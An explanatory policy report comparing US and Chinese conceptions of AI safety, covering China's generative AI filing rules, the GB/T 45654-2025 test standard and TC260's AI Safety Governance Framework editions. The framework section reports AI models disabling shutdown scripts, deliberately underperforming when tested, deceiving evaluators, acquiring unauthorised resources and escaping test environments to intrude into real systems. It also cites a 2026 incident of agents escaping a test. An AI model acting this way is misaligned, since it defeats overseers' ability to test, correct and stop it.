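# What the United States and China Mean by AI Safety, and What a Joint Mandate Could Cover

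## "AI safety" in Chinese and American policy language

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence systems, and officials in both countries say they want those systems to be safe. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judges in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements between the two are probably out of reach for now and that each should work on safety in parallel with the other. Others want more, up to a treaty or an international AI safety agency with both countries as members. No such agency exists, and before anyone could found one, the two governments would have to establish whether they mean the same thing by "AI safety."

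### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection against an adversary such as a hacker or a hostile state. In Chinese, a neighbouring word usually makes the meaning clear: *shipin anquan* is food safety, and *guojia anquan* is national security. But the compound for AI, *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), is ambiguous. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that it can refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad, to the protection of models against hacking, or to content security, which is control over what AI systems output, including politically forbidden material. Where the context is unclear, he translates *anquan* as "safety/security".

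Translation can change what an official phrase appears to mean. In October 2018 Xi spoke at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. Xinhua (2018), the state news agency, reported in English that he insisted AI be "safe, reliable and controllable". DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the longer Chinese report, which a group of American specialists published days later, has "secure, reliable, and controllable". To an English reader, "safe" suggests that Xi wanted AI that does not hurt people, while "secure" suggests he wanted AI that no enemy can break into, steal or cut off.

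The surrounding text is the best guide to which meaning Xi intended. In his 2018 speech, he used the phrase just after discussing the protection of the people's interests and national security, and elsewhere he said he wanted China to hold the core technologies "in our own hands". Sheehan concludes that Chinese leaders who used the phrase in those years were thinking more about national security and sovereign control of AI than about the technical safety of the systems. A Party meeting in May 2023 supports this reading. Xi, who chaired it, paired the defence of "political security" with better "security governance" of AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023).

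At the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi added to the phrase. He asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response in order to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, "ensure" that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Two American translations of the official account render *anquan* here as "safety". They are *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Monitoring and emergency response do fit "safety" better than "security". But "controllable" is ambiguous too. In the same speech Xi called for chips and basic software that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "autonomous and controllable", by which Chinese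 officials mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for them. An English reader who takes "controllable" to be about machines escaping their makers may be reading in a worry that Xi did not have.

Other translations show that the choice of "safety" or "security" in English is weak evidence of what a Chinese text means by *anquan*. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is the English version of a draft Chinese national standard whose title contains *anquan* twice, translated once in "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". According to CSET's note, the drafters mainly wanted to stop AI systems from producing content that the Party finds objectionable. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper is titled "AI Security", although the white paper traces its subject back to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen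 Hawking's worries, which most English speakers would call safety concerns. In the first paragraphs of the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *全球人工智能治理倡议*, *anquan* refers in turn to security among states, something to be balanced against economic development, a property of the technology and the safety of society.

### Three families of harm

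The word "safety" is not enough to identify what a government fears, so classifying the fears themselves is more useful. Nearly everything that Chinese and American officials discuss under "AI safety" falls into three categories.

- *Harm through content and to social order* comes from what AI systems say or show, and from their effects on public opinion and social life. Disinformation, deepfakes and child sexual abuse imagery belong here. So does political speech that the Chinese authorities forbid, and so does a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot.
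- *Deliberate misuse for mass harm* means that a person, group or state uses AI to kill or injure on a large scale, for example by building a biological weapon or by attacking a power grid.
- *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop. Nobody need intend the harm.

These categories are based on the cause of harm, whereas a risk counts as catastrophic because of its size, meaning mass death or damage on the scale of a national disaster or worse. Misuse for mass harm is catastrophic almost by definition, and loss of control could be. Most harm through content is not, though some writers dispute this. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton for the view that AI that helps authoritarian governments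 shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk. On that view, Chinese content control is one of the dangers an agency should guard against, and it is hard to imagine China joining an agency on those terms.

Chinese policy at the highest level includes all three families. In the 2023 initiative, China opposed using AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs, called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised crime, and asked governments to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". So the two countries differ less in which harms they list than in how much weight they give each one and which officials can act on it.

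### The bodies that make policy

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces the binding rules on online content and generative AI, and companies must register their public models with it before launch. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and China Media Project places it directly under the Party's propaganda department. The committee known as TC260 writes technical standards for cybersecurity and AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes TC260 as part of the official national standards body, while Sheehan and Singer, both of Carnegie, count it among the organisations under the CAC, and its working agenda supports their classification. The foreign ministry presents China's positions on AI to other governments.

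The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and research centres, has met foreign safety institutes on China's behalf since February 2025. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, it does not appear to have a structure for testing models itself, unlike the American and British institutes. Its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*, reversing the order in the English name.

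The White House sets the direction of US AI policy, largely through executive orders, which the next president can withdraw. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance, the best known being its AI Risk Management Framework. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and works with the companies that build them. CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025.

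These bodies only partly correspond. NIST and TC260 both publish nonbinding guidance on AI risk, but Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster. The CAC has no American counterpart, because no federal agency licenses chatbots according to what they say. If the two governments sent their most experienced AI officials to a joint agency, China's delegation could well include people who have spent their careers on content control, and the American delegation would have nobody who does that job.

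### What a mandate decides

A mandate is the legal text that sets out what an international body may and may not do. Governments write it when they found the body, and the staff cannot go beyond it without the founders' consent. The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, shows how much the wording matters. Under Article III, the agency applies safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, to material and equipment that it has supplied or supervised, and to anything else only when the states concerned ask. After the statute took effect in 1957, a country that built a reactor without the agency's help could therefore keep inspectors out by not asking for safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of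 all their peaceful nuclear activities. It does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China.

The stated purpose of safeguards matters as much as their reach. Under the statute, the agency's safeguards exist to keep material from furthering "any military purpose". Under the 1968 treaty, they have the narrower purpose of keeping it out of "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". A submarine's reactor is military but not an explosive device, so a country with a standard agreement under the treaty may withdraw submarine fuel from normal inspection.

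A mandate for AI would raise both problems and add a translation problem. The IAEA statute has equally authentic texts in several languages, including Chinese and English, and an AI agency with both countries as members would probably work the same way. Suppose its founders gave it authority over "AI safety" in the English text and over 人工智能安全 in the Chinese. Beijing could then ask the agency to act against foreign chatbots that spread what it regards as separatist propaganda, American officials could object that they had never agreed to this, and each side could cite an authentic text. The founders could avoid this dispute by limiting the mandate to loss of control and misuse for mass harm, but the agency would then have no authority over deepfakes, including those that worry both governments.

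### The usual contrast and the case for testing it

In the usual account, China regulates AI to control what people read, keep society stable, and protect the Party's rule and the country's sovereignty, while the West worries that AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control.

There is good evidence for the Chinese half. Sheehan and Singer see real change in Chinese thinking, but they still write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. China Media Project bases its argument on the word *anquan*. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security", and Singer took it as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agree on safeguards against catastrophe. But ten of the seventeen also contributed to a national standard that lists violations of "core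 socialist values" as the first risk. China Media Project infers that the pledge also puts political security first. The evidence does not fully support this inference, because *anquan* is a broad term, and a company may help draft a content standard that it will have to follow and still mean something else when it promises to test its models for dangerous behaviour. The article is right, though, that the English text of a Chinese pledge does not establish what its signatories agreed to.

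In an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan described AI regulation from 2021 to mid-2023 as public opinion management, which the leadership left largely to the CAC. When the Party spoke of *anquan* in connection with AI, it mostly meant ideological security, political stability and content. The exception was the science ministry, whose expert committee had asked in 2021 that AI remain under human control. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, prominent Chinese computer scientists began to warn publicly about catastrophic risks, and the leadership took a more direct interest.

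Sheehan sees the strongest sign in the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party leadership sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The official English version calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, while a separate section covers the content of generative AI. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he leaves open exactly which ones. The commentaries that followed were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and only an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, discussed the risks of the most advanced models.

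China's motives are also in doubt. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think Beijing backs its new safety association mainly to gain a place in global discussions. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership leans towards control or growth depending on how strong it believes China's technology and economy to be. Concern about safety that rose while Chinese laboratories lagged could fade if economic growth became more urgent, or return once the laboratories caught up.

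One reason to test the usual contrast case by case is that both governments have changed position since 2024, the United States more abruptly. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024. By the time it was published, Trump had rescinded the Biden executive order that was central to the American side of the comparison. The paper reports that his administration avoided the word "safety" and quotes Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States removed the word from its safety institute's name in the same year that Chinese experts included it in the English name of theirs.

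The other reason is that there is no single Western view. Scientists in Western countries disagree about whether AI could threaten humanity, and some policy specialists regard the question as a distraction from existing harms, such as biased sentencing software. Some national safety institutes work mainly on privacy, bias and abusive imagery, while others work on attacks against infrastructure and loss of control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a statement one would not expect from Vance. Much therefore depends on whom one compares. The CAC's content rules have little in common with Clark's concerns. But Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-signed a 2023 warning that unchecked AI could end in human extinction, and on that subject he is closer to Clark than Vance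 is.

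## China's content rules for generative AI

Two documents largely determine whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China. One is a short 2023 regulation, the interim measures on generative AI. The other is a technical standard, in force since November 2025, that describes how to test a model.

### From trained model to public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the interim measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect that August. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 2, the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A start-up could therefore let its own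 engineers work with a model without being subject to the measures. If it then launches the model to the public, it must have trained it on data from lawful sources and obtained consent for any personal information used.

Article 4 requires the company to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony. The company must keep the chatbot from producing obscene or false material, or content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism. It must also prevent discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and avoid endangering anyone's physical or mental health.

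Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which means roughly that it can influence what many people think or do. The CAC has expanded this filing requirement into a register of the services themselves. The Chinese term for filing, *beian* (备案), means putting something on record, but in practice filing works more like a licence because, as China Media Project points out, the model has to pass the CAC's standards.

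The start-up would apply through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC would complete the filing. A company whose chatbot calls another firm's filed model through a software interface only has to register with the local office. Both companies must show users the name and official number of the model behind the service. By 31 October 2026 the authorities had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's regular notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's notice gives no figure for services that it turned away, so the size of the register is poor evidence of how strict the examination is.

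If the chatbot produces illegal content after the launch, the company must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign chatbot breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which could mean blocking it.

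### What the test looks for

The technical standard is GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET has translated in full. The government issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The catalogue entry *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) lists it as "recommended", but a company that wants to file can hardly ignore it, because its drafters wrote it to support filing and official testing.

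An appendix lists 31 "main safety risks" in five groups. A company must write its own bank of test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The last column of the table shows the resulting minimum number of questions.

| Group | Risks | What the group includes | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information | 400 |
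| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of a likeness | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine, counselling and finance | 40 |

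These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: incitement to subvert the state, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or the undermining of "social stability". The other risks under core socialist values have counterparts in many countries, but Chinese officials can read them broadly. One organisation that helped draft the standard also helped write sample questions sold as a supplement to it. According to China Media Project, those questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism and extremism. The questions have no official force, but they suggest how people close to the drafting understood the categories.

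Most of the remaining risks, including discrimination, privacy violations, defamation and bad medical advice, also come up in European and American debates about AI. China's list leaves out some Western concerns, however, such as political bias against a government's critics.

No item on the list mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A regulator might classify bomb-making instructions as "promotion of terrorism" or place them under the catch-all for other illegal content, but the standard does not require any questions about them. It does require some ordinary cybersecurity measures. Companies must look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users.

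### How many wrong answers a model may give

Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company takes a random sample and must not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers the first 29 risks. It checks again after collection. Once the company has filtered the data, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must pass. The company then uses keyword searches and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) to check at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent must pass.

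The company tests the model itself with three banks of questions.

- The main bank of at least 2,000 covers all 31 risks, in every language and medium that the service supports.
- A bank of at least 500 contains questions that the model must refuse to answer. It covers the values and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each.
- Another bank of at least 500 contains questions that the model must *not* refuse. These deal with China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

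The last bank is meant to catch models that avoid forbidden content by refusing to answer, so a chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail. The company must update the banks at least monthly and the separate library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords at least weekly.

The start-up's model has to pass every test. Reviewers check its answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the main bank, and at least 90 percent must contain none of the 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, that allows 100 bad answers. Software then grades at least 1,000 questions against the same limit. The company also draws at least 300 questions that the model must refuse and 300 that it must answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second, which allows 15 mistakes in each group of 300.

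The Chinese government worries about subversion, yet its standard allows as many as 100 bad answers, partly because the test covers the model's raw output, before any filtering. In the finished service, the company must also screen what users type, employ staff to monitor quality, and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material.

Still, the main score is an average over all the subjects. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on subversion, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to every one would have used only a quarter of the failures it is allowed. The CAC may well look more closely at such answers, and inspectors have the legal power to do so, but the written rules set no separate threshold for them.

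### What changed from the 2024 version

The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 released in February 2024, which CSET also translated. It keeps the same list of 31 risks, question bank sizes and pass rates. Most of the other changes are practical. The standard adds rules for models that run on a phone, which must include a keyword filter and keep safety logs. It no longer requires companies to assess their chip supply, or to suspend a user after three forbidden entries in a row or five in a day. Companies now set the threshold for suspension themselves.

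The 2024 version was more specific about who was responsible for the results. A company could assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assessed itself, at least three people had to sign the report, including its legal representative and the people in charge of safety and of legal compliance. The 2025 version has no signature rule.

For a joint agency, the most important deletion is a sentence in the general provisions of TC260's 2024 document that was left out of the 2025 standard. In it, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document had no test questions or pass rate for loss of control or misuse for mass harm, but companies had to follow it in order to file. TC260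 may simply have moved the subject to a separate risk framework that covers such dangers, but that framework is voluntary.

### The rules added in 2026

The main addition in 2026 deals with a different danger, that people become attached to chatbots that imitate human company. On 10 April the CAC and four other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the measures cover services for the public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. An AI girlfriend is an obvious example, while a chatbot that answers tax questions is probably outside the definition.

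China's rules for humanized interactive AI services require providers to notice quickly when a user is at risk and respond (Article 13), and to offer an easy way to leave the conversation (Article 19), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names emotional dependence and information security among the problems behind the rules. The December 2025 draft also barred these services from producing material that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activity, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

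These measures are harder to dismiss as censorship than the 2023 ones, because many people in the West also worry about chatbots and vulnerable users. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, calls the measures one of the first comprehensive national policies on the subject. The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures' definitions and their single standard for deciding which users are vulnerable, and propose that providers test for risks in advance.

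China's other steps in early 2026 were narrower or still in draft. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists measures on ethics review, standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans, which are computer-generated characters. The ethics measures cover AI activities in general, so they could apply to a laboratory before it launches anything. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, organisations whose work may raise ethical risks must set up a review committee, and experts must also review certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

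None of these documents is specifically about agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks such as running code or making purchases. A company that offers an agent to the public may well have to file it under the 2023 measures, which define generative AI by its ability to produce content. But the standard's test would grade the text the agent wrote, so it would largely miss the agent's actions.

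### Censorship, and whether the tests could do more

The objection that these rules are censorship is largely accurate. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, which introduces a companion standard on training data, includes a note explaining that the draft counts removing criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. The effects also seem visible in the products. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named none and described the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's recommended some and added praise for official policy. Asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing. The experiment was small, included no foreign models for comparison, and cannot separate the effect of the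 tests from that of the companies' own caution, but the answers are what one would expect from firms preparing for such tests.

Even granting all this, a defender of the system can point out that China legally requires chatbots to be tested before the public can use them, and the United States does not. American rules on ideological neutrality apply only to models that federal agencies buy. Chinese regulators already have the register, the power to inspect and a question bank that companies must keep up to date, so they could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks without a new law. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese guidance to become binding standards quickly, which supports this view.

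There is little evidence that China's filing system is expanding to cover catastrophic risk. The register does seem able to take on new subjects. Among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted one that offered human-like interaction, a few months after the rules on such services took effect. But emotional dependence is the kind of social harm the CAC has always policed. The one change to the testing standard that bears on catastrophic risk was TC260's removal of the sentence about weapons and self-replication.

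The test would also need a different design. Suppose TC260 added help with biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with the usual 50 questions. A draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 in full could still pass the main test. An occasional bad answer on political content is an embarrassment that filters can mostly catch, but one complete and correct answer about a pathogen might be enough to do great harm. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore test what a model can do when a determined user pushes it, which an average over routine questions does not measure. Companies probably should not set and mark such a test themselves. CSET already questions how far China can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while its AI companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

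Loss of control is even harder to fit into this system, because a model can escape its operators' control even if it is never offered to the public. The Hangzhou start-up could run a dangerous system in its own offices, and Article 2 of the interim measures would exempt it from filing as long as it offered nothing to the public. To cover that case, the Chinese government would need a rule that applies when a company trains a model or starts using it internally. The CAC could not create such a rule just by adding questions to the test.

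## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260, the committee behind China's chatbot test, has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework covers weapons and loss of control, which the test leaves out, as well as everyday faults such as biased output. Some of its advice concerns research and development, so it also applies to models that a company never offers to the public. The advice is not legally binding.

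### The three editions

Each edition of the framework lists risks and the technical and administrative measures for addressing them. The first has an official English text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second edition introduced principles for grading risks by seriousness, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

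TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that large models had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so the drafters had concentrated on agents. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprints the interview. A 2026 commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, finds that the new edition covers a much broader range of risks than the US Congress debates.

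| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Faults inherent in the technology; harms from its use | Adds "derivative" harms to society, such as lost jobs | Same three classes, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of such weapons | Extremists could extract weapons knowledge; developers should keep it out of training data | Principles call for agreed norms on "catastrophic risks"; OhmyNews reports that the list includes all the catastrophic risks on the American one |
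| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | The same, possibly after a sudden leap in intelligence; emergency shutdown as a remedy | Some models already deceive testers and resist shutdown; self-improvement calls for vigilance |
| Risk grading | None | By level of intelligence, type of application and scale | Same three factors; five levels, according to OhmyNews |
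| Political content | Generated content can threaten "ideological security" | "Information content risks" remain prominent | Ideological security and "cognitive warfare", according to OhmyNews |

The largest change on weapons came in the 2025 edition, which warned that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. For extreme situations, it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" so that people could stop a system quickly. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the edition had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer, who quote him, see real development in the text but ask how the Party ranks its nearly thirty risks. They do not expect content control to lose its place as the top priority.

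### What TC260 added in 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 states in its preface that AI already shows "自我递归提升的自加速态势", a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. The wording is restrained, but it describes as already visible a trend that many people in the West treat as hypothetical.

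The section on models is more concrete. It says that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, and may even actively deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions ("主动欺骗评测人员、隐藏真实能力、拒绝用户指令"). A text box lists cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 names no company, but the last case resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and intruded into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

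The framework describes three ways AI affects cybersecurity. Attackers can launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. Defences that depend on fixed rules may stop working. An agent with a legitimate task may also form an intention to attack on its own ("自发生成网络攻击意图"), which in serious cases could cause a large incident without warning. This last risk is a loss of control, whereas most discussions of AI and cyberattacks concern deliberate misuse.

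TC260 added an appendix on managing the risks of agents in general. According to a commentary in OhmyNews, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve high-risk operations, and revoke an agent's credentials when retiring it. Unlike the chatbot test, these measures address what an agent can do as well as what it writes.

TC260 also lists among the risks to AI the use of export controls by "个别国家" (certain countries) to cut off supplies of chips and software. An agency that adopted the whole Chinese list would therefore be treating American chip policy as a safety problem. OhmyNews reports that the framework's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

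China's framework uses the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", for several different problems. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese it can mean that a machine does not behave as intended or that people can no longer direct it. Version 3.0 of the framework uses it for agents that misbehave and also for a single robot that goes wrong in a group, for example in a warehouse. The official English text of version 2.0 even uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about weapons. A treaty that gave an agency authority over "loss of control" would need to define the term, or the Chinese text might cover factory accidents.

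### How guidance becomes binding

TC260 formally issued version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. 新华网's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists among the drafters the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. The acknowledgements for version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei. The specialists who wrote the text therefore worked for or with the regulator that would enforce any resulting rules.

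Wen describes the framework as a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, even though it is not mandatory law. A company may also follow it to gain customers' trust. The framework's contents can also enter binding rules by several routes.

The framework is being put into practice most actively through national standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grading. It also issues practice guides, which are less formal than standards. Two state banks and data centres belonging to the health, education and emergency ministries helped write its draft guide on the safe use of AI (January 2026), along with Alibaba and Huawei. These are the kind of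 bodies that would apply a general framework to their own sectors.

Most such standards are formally voluntary, but Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, drawing on Reuters reporting, says China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the state economic planning agency had already issued a policy listing "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. They asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and reserved the final decision for the user.

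China has also addressed AI safety through legislation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article sets no test that laboratories must pass and does not mention catastrophe. Regulators can now cite a national law, and not only guidance, when they write more detailed rules on AI risk.

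The third route is emergency planning. The national emergency response plan, which the Party and the government revised in February 2025, includes AI safety among the subjects officials should prepare for. Such a plan sets out what officials should do but places no duties on companies. Officials may also be less prepared than the plan calls for. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either the Chinese or the American government is ready for a real loss-of-control incident, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

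### The China AI Safety and Development Association

None of these routes involves the China AI Safety and Development Association, the body foreign governments would most likely take for China's AI safety institute. Its founders include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua, are among its leading figures.

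The association has official approval but little official power. Its members can pass on to ministries what they learn from foreign institutes, but the association does not write national standards and cannot make a company submit a model for testing. The CAC and TC260 hold the authority that a foreign negotiator would want to influence.

The association's diplomatic role is also uncertain. After the release of 2.0, Geopolitechs predicted that a Chinese-led world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China has since founded that organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. The cooperation principle in 3.0 names WAICO as an authoritative and open platform and does not mention the association. This fits the prediction, although the drafters may only have wanted to promote a new Chinese initiative. A partner that deals only with the association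 could be talking to respected scientists who cannot commit the government.

### State concern or specialists' opinion

Some scholars and diplomats read the framework as evidence that the Chinese state fears catastrophe. The best support for this reading is the resemblance between version 3.0 and Xi's words. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi asked for measures "to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Version 3.0 was published about two months after the memo. Its fifth principle lists the same four items in the same order and ends with "确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下" (ensuring that AI always remains under human control). The drafters were evidently repeating Xi's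 wording, so the principle is hard to dismiss as the private opinion of technicians.

ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited the framework the day after its release, when journalists asked about American warnings that AI could kill everyone. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, sees more common ground between the Chinese government and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, than people assume.

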